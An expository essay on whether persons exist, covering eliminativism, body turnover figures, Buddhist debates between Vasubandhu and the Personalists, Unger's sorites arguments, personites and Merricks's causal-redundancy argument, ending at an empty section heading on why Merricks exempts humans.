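# Are persons real, or only useful abstractions? Eliminativism about persons and what it means for choice and responsibility

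## What it means to say that there are no persons

Eliminativism about persons is the view that, strictly speaking, there are no persons. Its defenders hold that where people commonly speak of a person there are only smaller things, such as atoms, cells or passing mental events, arranged in a certain way, and that "person" is a convenient word for them collectively. They do not deny that bodies move, brains work, or thoughts and pains occur. Buddhist philosophers in India argued over views of this kind for more than a thousand years, and a few Western philosophers took them up in the twentieth century.

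### One human body

The body of a 70-kilogram adult contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms (a seven followed by 27 zeros), according to *How many atoms are in the human body?* from Jefferson Lab, an American physics laboratory. Nearly two-thirds of them are hydrogen, about a quarter are oxygen and about a tenth are carbon.

Cells are harder to count. Hatton, Galbraith and colleagues (2023), in *The human cell count and size distribution*, combined published measurements for some 400 cell types in 60 tissues. They estimated that a 70 kg man has roughly 36 trillion cells, of which 29 trillion are red blood cells and platelets, which have no nucleus. The estimates for a 60 kg woman and a ten-year-old child are 28 trillion and 17 trillion. These numbers are rough because published counts for a single cell type commonly differ by a factor of two to four, and occasionally by a factor of twenty.

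The body also replaces its cells, at very different rates. Sender and Milo (2021), in *The distribution of cellular turnover in the human body*, estimated that about 330 billion cells turn over every day, close to 90 percent of them blood cells. At that rate, the number of cells replaced equals the body's total of 30 trillion in about 90 days. This is the source of the mistaken popular idea that everybody gets a new body every three months. In fact, short-lived cells are replaced again and again while others last for years. Fischetti, in *Our Bodies Replace Billions of Cells Every Day*, more carefully describes "the equivalent of a new you", and notes that fat and muscle, which make up about 72 percent of cell mass, last 12 and 50 years on average. By weight, Sender and Milo estimated the turnover at only 80 grams a day. At that rate, the body would take about a year and a half to replace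 a mass equal to the 45 kg of cells in the man whom Hatton and colleagues describe. Some heart and brain cells may last a lifetime, although UVA School of Medicine's *The Distribution of Cellular Turnover in the Human Body* (2021) points out that the material inside them still changes.

Suppose an account recorded the position and motion of every atom, the activity of every cell, and every thought and sensation, with its time and causes, but never used the word "person". Eliminativists think this account would lack nothing, because there are no persons to mention. Others agree that it would lack nothing, but think it already includes persons, just as a complete account of some bricks and their arrangement already includes the wall. Still other philosophers think it would leave out persons, and that they are the most important thing to include.

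### Persons and selves

A person, in this debate, is the whole human individual, body and mind together, who (as we say) thinks, acts and is responsible for what they do. A self is a supposed inner essence or owner of experiences, distinct from the body and from the mental states it owns, and its existence is more doubtful. English usage blurs the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* entry avoids the word "self" because some writers use it to mean a person and others an unchanging, immaterial subject of consciousness.

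Classical Indian philosophers were more careful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personhood in Classical Indian Philosophy* explains that they used *ātman* for the essence of an individual, and that Buddhists used *pudgala* for the whole complex of body and mind. This made it easy to reject the essence and keep the individual, as the Cārvākas, the materialists of ancient India, did. They took a person to be a body with consciousness, and compared consciousness to the red colour that appears when someone chews betel leaf, areca nut and lime, none of which is red. Many modern philosophers similarly do without a soul or an inner owner, and do not think to doubt that there are people.

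Denying that persons exist is much rarer. The entry on Indian personhood names only two classical schools that did so, the Abhidharma Buddhists and the Advaita Vedānta school of Hindu philosophy. That count is probably too low, since the same entry also describes Nāgārjuna and Candrakīrti, of the Madhyamaka school of Buddhism, as irrealists about persons.

### The main positions

Reductionism about persons is the view that persons exist but consist in nothing more than bodies, brains and connected mental events. As Stone puts it in *Why There Still Are No People*, reductionists hold that facts about a person's identity over time rest on more particular facts that can be stated without mentioning persons.

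Some philosophers reject both reductionism and eliminativism and hold that persons are irreducible, that is, that a person is something more than body, brain and mental events. On one version of this view, the person, or the person's essence, is a soul. On another, which scholars often attribute to the Buddhist Personalists, or Pudgalavādins, there is no soul, and the person depends on body and mind but has new properties that facts about the parts cannot explain. Hidalgo (2021), in *Empty or Emergent Persons?*, reconstructs this "emergentist" position in some detail and then rejects it.

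Stone, an eliminativist, argues that if persons exist, they must be something more than bodies and brains, because nothing less could support the responsibility, remorse and hopes for the future that we attach to being the same person. Only an immaterial soul could do that. Science has no place for souls, so on a scientific view of the world there are no persons. A reductionist would question the first step and ask why ordinary physical and mental connections are not enough.

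Other eliminativists start from a claim about objects in general. Mereological nihilism is the view that things never combine to form a further thing, so only partless things exist. It implies that there are no dogs, only partless things arranged dogwise, and no persons, only "atoms arranged personwise". "Atom" here means whatever the smallest things turn out to be, since the atoms of chemistry have parts.

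If persons have parts, nihilism implies that there are no persons. But nihilism and eliminativism about persons are independent. A nihilist could still believe in persons by taking each of us to be a partless soul. Peter Unger argued from borderline cases that we do not exist, but allowed that there are large composite objects. Other philosophers deny that tables and stones exist but accept persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* (2011) gives the example of Peter van Inwagen, for whom living organisms are the only composite things. Trenton Merricks makes an exception for persons because he thinks they have causal powers of their own. This makes it hard to say how many philosophers are eliminativists about persons. PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll of philosophers, contain no question about this. The nearest question is about composition, where 8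 percent of the 574 who answered accepted or leaned towards nihilism.

### What "abstraction" can mean

People who doubt that persons are real often call them abstractions, and the word can carry three quite different claims.

Numbers are abstract objects, if there are any such objects, and have no location or weight. Philosophers disagree about whether abstract objects exist. In the PhilPeople survey, 38 percent favoured Platonism, which holds that they do, and 42 percent favoured nominalism, which holds that they do not. But people who call persons abstractions can hardly mean that persons are abstract objects in this sense, because persons, if they exist, have locations, weights and dates of birth.

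A description is abstract in another sense when it omits detail. A street map leaves out the potholes, and "She crossed the road" leaves out what 7 × 10²⁷ atoms did on the way. A high-level description like this refers to larger units instead of their small parts. Omitting detail does not make the description false, or make the road on the map less real. This leaves open when the larger units should count as real. One answer uses Daniel Dennett's term "real pattern", which means a regularity that lets one describe or predict the facts in fewer bits than a part-by-part account.

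Third, there are fictions, which are ways of talking that refer to nothing if taken literally but still serve a purpose. For example, a statistician can report that the average household has 2.4 members even though no such household exists. In Hidalgo's account of the Buddhist view, "person" is a useful fiction of this kind, because it would be hopeless to state the full truth about so many simple things and much more convenient to speak as if there were one thing.

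Eliminativists and reductionists can agree that talk about persons is a summary that leaves things out. Reductionists need to claim no more than that, but eliminativists must also show that the summary includes something that does not exist.

None of this makes persons an illusion. In an illusion, something seems other than it is, as a straight stick looks bent in water, and anyone who trusts the appearance is misled. Nobody misperceives the number seven, a map that omits potholes doesn't make anyone see a smooth road, and a statistician who writes of 0.4 of a person doesn't believe that fractions of people exist. An eliminativist can grant that you see exactly what is in front of you. There really is something in the chair that reflects light and will answer if you speak to it. The dispute is over whether the many things there make up one further thing. Advaita Vedānta philosophers, by contrast,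 did treat persons as illusory. They held that the only reality is a single pure consciousness, and that individual people belong to a cosmic illusion that ends with knowledge.

### Four separate questions

"Are persons real?" can be at least four questions, and an argument that settles one of them may leave the others untouched. It can mean:

- whether persons exist at all;
- whether they are basic, or exist only because other things do;
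- whether the same person lasts from one time to another;
- whether a single controller runs the body.

A country shows how the answers can differ. France exists, but it is not basic, because it could not exist without people, land and institutions. It has lasted while its entire population changed, and no single controller directs everything it does. Derek Parfit said that on the reductionist view persons exist only in the way nations exist.

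The first two questions are the ones most often confused. Someone can deny that tables are fundamental without being an eliminativist about tables, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on ordinary objects. Some philosophers want to drop the question of existence and keep only the question of fundamentality. Korman (2023), in *Why Care About What There Is?*, quotes several of them, including Theodore Sider, who proposes to restate nihilism as the view that "in the fundamental sense, there are no composite entities". A reductionist about persons could accept that view and still hold that persons exist.

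Whether persons exist is a separate question from whether they last over time. The turnover figures rule out the idea that a person persists by keeping all the same material, but they do not show that no person exists on any given day. Everyday speech adds to the confusion. When friends say that a man "is not the same person" since his illness, they mean that his character has changed, and they assume that he is still alive. The brain might also turn out to have several competing systems and no central one. This would count against a self that sits in command, but a person, understood as the whole individual, could still exist unless the word "person" is defined to require a single commander.

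### The pot and the chariot

Buddhist philosophers distinguished what is ultimately real from what is conventionally real. Conventionally real things fall between the plainly real and the plainly unreal, because they exist only as names or concepts that people apply to more basic things.

Vasubandhu, in the fourth century, gave a test for telling conventional from ultimate reality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory of Two Truths in India* (2011) sets out. A thing is conventionally real if the idea of it no longer arises once it is broken up, physically or in thought. A pot is conventionally real because nobody looking at its smashed pieces has the idea of a pot. Water is harder to break up physically, but it is also conventionally real, because no idea of water remains once its colour, shape and other properties are set aside in thought. Whatever survives every such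 division is ultimately real, and for Vasubandhu's school only indivisible, momentary items of matter and mind do so.

Buddhist texts sort these items into five "aggregates": matter, feeling, perception, dispositions and consciousness. If we apply the test to a person and separate the five aggregates, we find nothing else that could be the person, so the person has the same status as the pot.

Hidalgo lays out an argument about a chariot that reaches the same conclusion. The chariot seems not to be identical with its parts, because it is one and they are many. If it were something distinct from them, we would expect it to have or do something that the wheels, axle and frame do not already account for, and it does not seem to. So "chariot" is only a short way of referring to the parts in a certain arrangement. The step about one and many is less secure than it looks. A deck of cards is one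 deck and fifty-two cards, and counting the same stuff in two ways may not show that there are two things.

The Sautrāntika, a Buddhist school, used the word "fiction" only for what is not even conventionally real. Mark Siderits, a contemporary philosopher who defends a Buddhist view, applies the term more widely, calling pots, chariots and persons conceptual fictions. He also observes that conventional truths usually guide people to success, and he explains this by saying that conventional things depend on how the ultimately real ones are. Although Hidalgo and Siderits call their position Buddhist Reductionism, Hidalgo's version is eliminativist, because it holds that persons are strictly unreal. Chadha (2021), in *Eliminating Selves and Persons*, reads Vasubandhu as an eliminativist about persons too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Indian personhood, she would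 not even count persons as useful fictions, because they play the same role as selves and are just as dangerous.

### Why choice and responsibility come into it

This dispute matters to more than specialists because much seems to depend on persons. A choice seems to need somebody who weighs the options and makes it, and a promise seems to need somebody who gives it today and still exists to keep it next year. John Locke, in the seventeenth century, based the justice of reward and punishment on personal identity, and the Buddhist Personalists introduced persons as the bearers of moral responsibility. One of their surviving texts argues that if there are no persons, there is no killer and nothing that he has killed. Hidalgo's Buddhist Reductionist answers that we should treat a violent criminal as if he were real, since punishing him may prevent further suffering, although on this view nobody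 deserves the punishment.

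## Arguments from borderline cases

A sorites argument reaches an absurd conclusion through many small steps that each seem harmless. The original, traditionally credited to the Greek logician Eubulides, concerned a heap (*sōros* in Greek). One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so there are no heaps. In *Why There Are No People* (1979) and two companion papers, Peter Unger used this form of argument to deny the existence of stones, tables, people and himself.

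### A word with inconsistent rules

Unger asks the reader to imagine an object with a slightly odd shape that has no name in English, and to call it a "nacknick". Under the rules for this word, anything that differs only minutely in shape from a nacknick is also a nacknick, but some things differ from nacknicks so much that they are not.

Nobody learning the word would object to either rule. But suppose we line up a billion objects, from the original nacknick to something that clearly isn't one, each differing from its neighbour by about a billionth of the whole difference. If the original is a nacknick, so is the next object, and so on to the end of the line. The last object then both is and is not a nacknick, which is impossible. So there are no nacknicks, and even the object the reader first imagined isn't one.

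The rest of the case takes three premises:

1. The word "nacknick" is logically inconsistent.
2. "Person" is logically on a par with "nacknick", so if "nacknick" is inconsistent, "person" is too.
3. If "person" is logically inconsistent, there are no people.

Most of the dispute is about whether the two words are on a par. Unger argues that ordinary vague words follow the same two rules as "nacknick". A man of six feet six is tall, and a man of five feet six is not. But if a thousandth of an inch never makes the difference, we can get from the first man to the second in 12,000 steps and must conclude that the second is tall too. With half-inch steps, it takes only six to get from a man of six feet two, who is tall, to a man of five feet eleven, who is not.

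Nobody gave us rules for "person" the way Unger gave us rules for "nacknick". He answers this objection by imagining a society in which teachers recite such rules to children who already know the words. He thinks the rules would not surprise the children, which suggests that they had already learned them without hearing them.

One could reply that they had learned a weaker rule, that anything very close to a *clear example* of a nacknick is a nacknick. This rule doesn't produce a chain, because an object close to a clear example need not be a clear example itself. Unger objects that "clear example of a nacknick" is just as vague, so the learner would need a further rule for that phrase, then another, without end. If the phrase had a sharp boundary, "nacknick" would have one too and wouldn't be vague. But perhaps people learn words from examples without learning any rule about how similar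 an object must be. They would then have a habit of ignoring tiny differences, and a habit, unlike a rule, can lapse after a few thousand steps without contradiction.

### Taking away one cell at a time

In *I Do Not Exist*, one of the companion papers, the argument is about a body and its cells. Slightly regrouped, it consists of three claims that cannot all be true:

- I exist, and I consist of a finite number of cells.
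- Taking away one cell, the least important one I have, never ends my existence.
- One cell is not me.

If we remove one cell from a man who has 36 trillion, he still exists. The same is true of each further removal, so he should still exist when only one cell is left, but a single cell is not the man. Unger responds to this contradiction by keeping both claims about cells and rejecting the claim that the man exists.

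The version in *Why There Are No People* allows any life-support machinery that helps the remaining cells do their work, so the man need not die when his heart or liver fails. His body shrinks to a brain in a vat, then to half a brain, a sixteenth of one, and finally three living cells. Unger claims only that a person stands in some close relation to a group of cells, so people who believe in souls can accept his premises too. He argues that each removal leaves somebody there, yet everyone agrees that ten cells or fewer don't support a person.

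Pruss (2024), in *Modal details in Unger's argument against his existence*, points out that the argument in *I Do Not Exist* is invalid as Unger wrote it. Its premises are about Unger as he is now, with a great many cells, but the reasoning applies them to the smaller creatures left after cells are removed. To make the argument valid, we have to say that *necessarily*, whenever I exist, I have many cells and can lose the least important one, which is much less obvious. Each of us may once have been an embryo with only a few cells, and there might be a state in which losing any cell would be fatal. Pruss concludes that "I exist" is by far the most probable of the three premises, since it concerns only how things are now, while the others concern how things would be in strange circumstances. This is a good reason to doubt the removal claim, though it does not tell us at which cell the claim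 fails.

### Ways to keep persons

Epistemicists hold that there is a sharp boundary and that nobody can find out where it is. For some number of cells there is a person, and with one cell fewer there is not. This view requires no change to ordinary logic, and it allows the boundary to be trivial, since it may mark only where a word stops applying. But it is hard to see what could put the boundary at one cell and not at the next, since the way people use the word "person" seems too imprecise to do it. Unger made the same objection about stones. If one atom can make the difference, then some stones made of many billions of atoms would need every one of them to go on existing.

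Others say that truth comes in degrees. In the case of the tall men, "if this man is tall, so is the next one down" could fall short of complete truth by one part in 12,000. The shortfalls add up, so after 12,000 steps the conclusion is not true at all. This explains well why every step seems fine, since each is almost perfectly true. But the theory needs exact degrees of truth, which seem at least as arbitrary as an exact boundary, and there must still be a last man who is tall to the full degree. On the usual way of working out the degrees, "he is tall or he isn't" is also only half true of a man in the middle.

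Supervaluationists think that a vague word has many acceptable sharpenings, or ways of making it precise that respect the clear cases. A sentence is definitely true if it is true under every sharpening, and definitely false if it is false under every sharpening. Suppose, for illustration, that any cut-off between 10 and 20 billion cells would be an acceptable sharpening of "person". Each sharpening has a cut-off, so "losing one cell never makes the difference" is false under all of them, and the argument fails. It is therefore true that some cell makes the difference, but because the cut-off varies between sharpenings, there is no particular cell of which this is true.

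On the supervaluationist view, a claim that something exists can be true without being true of any particular thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* illustrates this with David Lewis's point that I can owe you a horse without there being any particular horse that I owe you. The view also answers Unger's argument that there can be no borderline cases because a word either applies to a thing or does not. A supervaluationist can agree that "either this is a person or it isn't" is true under every acceptable way of making "person" precise, without accepting that one of the two halves is true under all of them.

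Denying that there are persons looks simpler than any of these, since it keeps the claims about cells and needs no new theory of truth. But critics can object that the argument refutes itself, because it implies that nobody exists to understand it. Unger regarded this as a paradox he could accept. It is also unclear where the denials should end.

### Other things the argument would remove

Unger expected that we could replace the faulty words with precise ones without giving up much of common sense. The philosopher W. V. Quine similarly suggested that we might stipulate the minimum number of grains in a heap. Grim, in *What Won't Escape Sorites Arguments* (1982), argued that such repairs fail. He considers replacing "swizzle stick", the term for a rod used to stir drinks, with "1-billion-atom swizzle stick". The new term seems to avoid the sorites argument because it no longer applies to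 an object that loses an atom. But a 1-billion-atom swizzle stick is still a swizzle stick, so if there are no swizzle sticks, there are none with a billion atoms.

So Grim defines a "gizzle gick" as a set of plastic molecules at most 100 molecules short of the nearest physical approximation to an ideal shape. The definition doesn't mention swizzle sticks, but anyone handed a gizzle gick would agree that it was a swizzle stick in the ordinary sense, so the original argument applies to it as well. The same reasoning applies to large objects, small objects and red objects.

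The sorites argument against persons also seems to apply to the eliminativist's replacement for them, "atoms arranged personwise". If we take one atom away from atoms arranged personwise, the rest are surely still arranged personwise, but a single atom is not. Anyone who gives up persons because of the sorites would then have to give up "atoms arranged personwise" too.

In *Taking Sorites Arguments Seriously*, Grim asks what a language immune to sorites arguments would be like. None of its terms could imply, or refer to the same things as, any ordinary term that is vulnerable to them. Nor could anyone learn the language from examples, because a word learned this way must also apply to things the learner cannot tell apart from the examples. Grim does not claim to have found the mistake in Unger's reasoning, but if Grim is right, nobody could learn the reformed language that Unger proposed.

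Many mereological nihilists, who deny that there are things with parts, count it in their favour that they can solve the sorites paradox about stones by saying that there are no stones. Rettler, in *Mereological Nihilism and Puzzles about Material Objects* (2018), objects that a similar paradox arises for a partless thing that is for sale. At a price of nothing it is not expensive, and adding one cent never makes an inexpensive thing expensive, so it is not expensive at any price. Denying that there are things with parts doesn't solve this paradox. The nihilist needs another solution, such as positing a hidden boundary or counting a vague statement as true only if it is true on every way of making it precise, and either of these would also have solved the paradox about stones. Rettler argues that the same holds for all seven of the puzzles that people have used to support nihilism.

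Unger thinks that all such vague words apply to nothing, so he could escape this objection by accepting that nothing is expensive. But then he has to accept the consequence that Grim describes. Nihilists who say that some things are expensive, or that some atoms are arranged personwise, avoid that consequence, but they can no longer use the sorites as a reason to deny that persons exist.

### One body or 1,024

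The edge of a body raises a related puzzle, the problem of the many. Skin cells that are flaking off are neither clearly part of you nor clearly not. If there are ten such cells, each could be counted in or out, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, collections made up of all your definite cells and some selection of the doubtful ones. With thirty doubtful cells, there are more than a billion. These collections occupy almost the same space and share the same brain, and each seems equally qualified to be your body. Either all of them are human bodies, or only one is, for no apparent reason, or none is.

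This argument differs from a sorites because it does not depend on tiny steps that add up. Unger stresses the difference in *The Mental Problems of the Many* and shows that the competing collections can even be the same size. In the example with ten doubtful cells, 252 of the 1,024 collections include exactly five of them, so those 252 all have the same number of cells.

By then Unger had changed his mind. He "blush[es] to recall" his papers of 1979, and takes it as undeniable that he exists. He doesn't much mind having billions of overlapping bodies or digestive systems, which he thinks is little more than a matter of how one chooses to speak. But he cannot believe that billions of separate subjects are tasting the same piece of chocolate, each under the illusion of being the only one there. A soul would solve this, because all the bodies could then serve a single experiencer. Bynoe and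 Jones, in *Solitude without Souls*, consider the appeal to souls an overreaction. They think the solution depends only on its structure, which someone who doesn't believe in souls can also adopt.

The view that millions of overlapping people exist where we see only Charlie also raises a difficulty about choice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the philosopher Hud Hudson. When Charlie raises her arm, the millions of people who share it must raise it too. We normally think that if one person cannot help doing whatever another does, at most one of them is acting freely. So at most one of these millions of people is acting freely.

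There are less drastic answers. Lewis suggested that in everyday life we count things that are almost identical as one, much as we would say that someone who crosses two highways where they briefly merge has crossed one road. Woods, in *Many, but One*, argues that the many candidates are collectively identical to a single thing. Supervaluationists hold that every way of making "person" precise picks out exactly one candidate, so "there is one person in the chair" is definitely true even though it is unsettled which candidate that is.

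One can also deny that every candidate is a person. Suppose all ten doubtful cells fell off. What remained would be a person, and it already exists now. But we can infer that it is already a person only if we assume that a thing's surroundings never affect whether it is one. The encyclopedia entry questions the same assumption about clouds. When more droplets gather around a cloud, the original droplets are unchanged, but they now make up only part of a cloud. Similarly, a thing that would be a person by itself may be only most of a person while it is part of something larger.

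### Shorter-lived people

Mark Johnston found that many person-like things may also overlap in time. Many philosophers think that a person has earlier and later parts, as a road has stretches. If every such stretch is a thing in its own right, then there are things just like you that began later than you did or will end sooner. Johnston calls them personites. If we cut a life of eighty years only at midnight, it has about 427 million stretches shorter than the whole.

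Ordinary prudence raises the moral problem. Suppose a woman works through a dreary course in Hungarian before a holiday in Hungary, and the holiday makes up for it. The personite that ends the day before departure gets the drudgery but no holiday. If it thinks and suffers as she does, it seems to deserve the same consideration, and she has made it suffer for somebody else's benefit. Punishment is also a problem, because it hurts not only the criminal but also personites that did not exist when the crime took place. Johnston concludes that we must either deny that there are personites or give up some central moral beliefs.

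In *The personite problem remains*, Noonan (2025) replies to Martin Montminy and Anthony Russo's attempt to avoid this choice. They argue that when moral questions are at stake, what "will happen" to a personite should include whatever happens to the later stages of the person, so a personite that wanted the person to enjoy Hungary gets what it wanted. Noonan objects that this changes the usual interpretation of such sentences just to remove the problem. He also offers cases in which the relevant wish is probably missing. A seven-year-old whose parent makes her do her homework may have no wishes about her career at twenty-one, so it is hard to see what the personite that ends on her eighth birthday gains. A dog on a strict diet has no plans for its health. Noonan thinks that Montminy and Russo still have to explain why the relation that unites the stages of a whole person is the only one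 that counts morally.

One possible reply is that a personite is only part of a person and has no separate claim, as with the cloud within a larger cloud. Noonan responds that, on our ordinary moral code, no relation to another being can take away the moral standing of something that suffers. This principle assumes that when one pain occurs in two overlapping things, there are two sufferers to consider, which a reductionist can deny. One can also avoid the problem by denying that every stretch of a life is a separate thing, so personites are a stronger objection to a very generous view of what exists than to persons.

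Eliminativists don't have to worry about personites. But if only passing pains and pleasures exist, it is no easier to explain how a pleasant week in Hungary makes up for a dull one at home.

### Words and things

Unger meant his argument to be about a concept, as two of his examples show. In the first, every man is nine or ten feet tall. A philosopher in that world could still argue that there are no tall men by imagining a world like ours and working down through the heights in it. In the second, unchanging, indivisible minds without bodies share our word "person". They have no cells to remove one by one, but by imagining creatures like us they could show that the word is inconsistent and conclude that they themselves were not persons.

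Strangely, these minds think, feel and never wear away gradually, yet they would fail to be persons only because the word "person" is inconsistent when applied to other creatures in another world. This seems to be a discovery about the word. To draw a conclusion about what exists, Unger needs his third premise, that an inconsistent word applies to nothing. That premise obviously holds for "perfectly square triangle", but it may not hold for vague words such as "person". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matti Eklund and Roy Sorensen agree with Unger that vague concepts bring inconsistent beliefs with them, but they conclude only that some of those beliefs are false. If "one cell never makes a difference" is one of the false ones, there can still be people, even though everyone who understands the word is inclined to accept that belief.

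Vagueness does limit what persons could be. If a person consists of cells, then at some stages between the whole body and the last three cells, the question "is anyone still there?" has no answer that we could discover. Someone who insists that the answer must always be yes or no has to accept either a hidden boundary at a single cell or an indivisible soul. A reductionist can say instead that once we know how many cells are left and what they can still do, we only have to decide how to use the word "person". The flaking skin cells raise the smaller question of where a person ends. There can be someone in the chair even if that question is unsettled, just as there can be a country on each side of a disputed border.

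## Arguments that persons do no causal work of their own

If a person consists of atoms, and the atoms already account for everything the person seems to do, there may be no reason to believe that the person also exists. This argument doesn't depend on borderline cases, so it would apply even to a body with sharp edges. Buddhist philosophers used a version of it against other Buddhists. The American philosopher Trenton Merricks published another in 2001, though he thinks it rules out baseballs but not people.

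### The chariot and the tree

The comparison between a person and a chariot goes back to early Buddhist scripture. Carpenter's *The Sāṁmitīyas and the Case of the Missing Who* quotes a verse in which Māra, a figure who stands for confusion, asks the nun Vajirā who made this being and where it came from. She answers that there is no being here, only a heap of elements, and that people say "a being" when the aggregates are present just as they call an assembly of parts a "chariot".

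The chariot argument given earlier is one case of a general argument against wholes, the neither-one-nor-many argument. In Hidalgo's version, slightly condensed, it has six steps:

1. If there are wholes, each is either identical with its parts or distinct from them.
2. A whole and its parts have incompatible properties (the chariot is one, the parts are many), and things with incompatible properties are not identical.
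3. So no whole is identical with its parts.
4. Facts about the parts entirely explain the properties of a whole.
5. If facts about the parts entirely explain a thing's properties, the thing is not distinct from the parts.
6. So no whole is distinct from its parts either, and there are no wholes.

The deck of cards example already gives some reason to doubt step 2. Step 5 is just as important, and Hidalgo supports it by imagining that the chariot crashes into a tree and knocks it down. If both the chariot and its parts knocked the tree down, the fall had two sufficient causes, which philosophers call overdetermination. It is simpler to say that the parts knocked the tree down and leave the chariot out.

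But explaining a thing's properties does not usually show that the thing doesn't exist. A chemist can explain why ice floats by describing how its molecules fit together, without showing that there is no ice. So step 5 depends on the appeal to simplicity, and the argument is less conclusive than its numbered steps make it look.

### Vasubandhu against the Personalists

The Personalists, a group of five early Buddhist schools (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Pudgalavada Buddhist Philosophy*), would not treat the person like the chariot. Carpenter (2010), in *Persons Keeping Their Karma Together*, cites an observation that one of these schools, the Sāṃmitīyas, at one time had more followers than any other Buddhist group except the Mahāyāna. The Personalists agreed with other Buddhists that there is no self, but held that the person is real and is neither the same as the aggregates nor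 different from them. They called its relation to the aggregates inexplicable.

Vasubandhu argued that the Personalists must say either that the person is the aggregates or that it is something else. If it is the aggregates, they agree with him that "person" is only a name for those elements. If it is something else, they have brought back the soul that Buddhists reject.

He could also test the second alternative, that a person is something separate from the aggregates, by a standard most Buddhist philosophers accepted, that real things have causes and effects. We can say what causes a moment of seeing (an eye and something visible, among other things) and what follows from it. It is much harder to say what causes a lasting person separate from the aggregates, or what this person does that the aggregates don't. If nothing causes it, it never changes, and then it cannot explain why anything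 happens at one time and not another. Buddhists used the same reasoning against an eternal creator God. So the lasting person is not real, and the word "person" can only name the aggregates.

One surviving Personalist treatise shows that the school also saw a problem with identifying the person with the aggregates. The person would then come and go whenever they did, and nobody would last long enough to be reborn. The Personalists therefore held that the person is neither identical with the aggregates nor separate from them. It is hard to judge how well they defended this position, because most of their writings are lost. Carpenter notes that Vasubandhu's attack is one of only three surviving accounts of the view, and that one of the other two is also hostile.

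### Growth and murder

The Personalists also had a positive argument, that some things that happen cannot be described without mentioning persons. One example is their claim that without persons there is no killer, which Carpenter retells as a detective story. After a shooting we can list many facts, such as a pounding heart, the smell of smoke and a finger on a trigger, but neither the heart nor the finger committed the murder. A list of momentary elements gives us only one arrangement followed by another. A murder needs an intention, a movement that kills, and certain perceptions and feelings, all connected in the right way. Similarly, a list of the successive states of a child's body leaves out that each is a stage in the development of one child.

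Vasubandhu replied that we group elements into persons because it is useful. Carpenter thinks the Personalists had a good answer. If there is no murder until we have grouped the elements into persons, we cannot have grouped them in order to deal with murder.

Hidalgo tries to escape the circle by finding a purpose that doesn't involve persons. He suggests that pain is bad whether or not it belongs to anybody, and that treating certain groups of elements as persons may reduce it. This breaks the circle but doesn't explain why some groupings would reduce pain and others would not. On Carpenter's reading, the Personalists explain this by saying that some elements really belong to one another, as a basic fact with no further explanation.

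Vasubandhu has a simpler explanation. My intention led to my deed and yours did not. Both sides accept these causal connections, which hold whether or not anyone finds them useful. A bare list of elements does leave out the murder, but a list that included every causal connection among them might leave out only the word "murder". So the argument from murder works against the bare list, but it is less clear that it works against the fuller one.

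### Emergence as a defence of persons

Some modern philosophers defend the Personalists by interpreting them as emergentists. Christian Coseru, for example, reads them as holding that mental states have new causal powers that we cannot analyse in terms of the physical states they depend on. Carpenter says that a person's aggregates have "emergent functionality", meaning that they can act and bear responsibility only as a whole, but she doesn't ascribe the full metaphysical doctrine of emergence to the Personalists. Emergence would let the Personalists reject step 4 of the chariot argument, since the parts would no longer explain everything about the whole.

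Hidalgo objects that "emergence" can mean several things and that none of them helps. Weather is emergent in a weak sense: it surprises us even when we understand the physics, but somebody with complete knowledge and unlimited computing power could deduce it. A reductionist can say the same of persons. Another kind of emergence would give persons properties of their own but no effects. It would then be a mystery how anyone could know about them, and persons could not act, since acting is a way of having effects.

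The Personalists therefore need strong emergence, on which persons have powers that their parts lack and use those powers to affect the parts. Hidalgo asks whether such a person can change without any change in the aggregates. If it can't, the person depends on things that last only a moment, and so should be just as short-lived. If it can, the person is independent of body and mind, and becomes another unchanging cause that can't explain why anything happens when it does.

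The first half of this dilemma is weaker than the second. A queue outside a bakery depends at every moment on the people in it, but it can last all morning even if nobody stays more than ten minutes. Hidalgo replies that something must tie the successive stages together, and that causation is too common to do this. For example, he has caused his children to have memories of birthday parties, but he is not his children. This rules out causation alone, but not a more specific connection, such as the way a person's own intentions and memories carry over from day to day.

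He also argues against Carpenter's suggestion that the right elements simply belong together, using a story from a Buddhist treatise of the second or third century. A traveller spends the night in a deserted house, where two demons are quarrelling over a corpse. They ask him which of them brought it, and he tells the truth. The demon who loses the argument tears off his arm, and the other replaces it with the corpse's arm. They continue until the traveller's whole body comes from the corpse, then eat his original parts and leave. Later he tells some monks that he doesn't know whether he is a man.

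Hidalgo asks how much of the original body must remain for the original man to be there. Any threshold seems arbitrary, since 49.999999 percent and 50.000001 percent differ by almost nothing. This is a sorites argument, and the Personalists have fewer ways to resist it than other people do. People who think that persons exist only by convention can leave borderline cases to convention, but the Personalists count persons among the ultimately real things, so they have to accept a hidden boundary or say that ultimate reality is itself vague.

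The story is also less damaging than Hidalgo suggests, because the traveller still remembers the demons. If belonging together is mainly a matter of mental connections, he has survived with a new body.

### The baseball and the window

Merricks's argument has nothing to do with rebirth, but its structure is close to that of the tree and the chariot. As Merricks (2003) explains in his *Précis of Objects and Persons*, he thinks there are no statues, chairs or planets, only atoms arranged statuewise, chairwise and so on. His main example is a baseball that shatters a window:

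1. The atoms arranged baseballwise, acting together, cause the window to shatter.
2. If there is a baseball, it is causally irrelevant to whether the atoms do this.
3. So if the baseball also causes the window to shatter, the shattering is overdetermined, and so is everything else that a baseball ever causes.
4. We should not believe in overdetermination on this scale unless something forces us to.
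5. So we should deny that there are baseballs.

In step 2, "causally irrelevant" means that the baseball is not one of the atoms and doesn't supply part of the force alongside them, as one of two people pushing a car would. It also means that the baseball doesn't cause the atoms to shatter the window, and that they don't cause it to do so.

Merricks thinks our experiences of seeing and feeling baseballs are no objection to his view, because the atoms would give us the same experiences without a baseball. In his *Replies* to critics (2003), he compares belief in baseballs with the claim that his neighbour's dog and the tree in his backyard make up a third object, the dog-and-tree. Someone might claim to hear this object barking and creaking in the wind, but we would hear those sounds even if it did not exist, so they are no evidence for it. Merricks thinks that seeming to see a statue is equally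 poor evidence that the statue exists, and that belief in statues needs to be supported by philosophical argument. He says that ordinary beliefs about statues are false, although for practical purposes they are "nearly as good as true".

### Why Merricks exempts human beings

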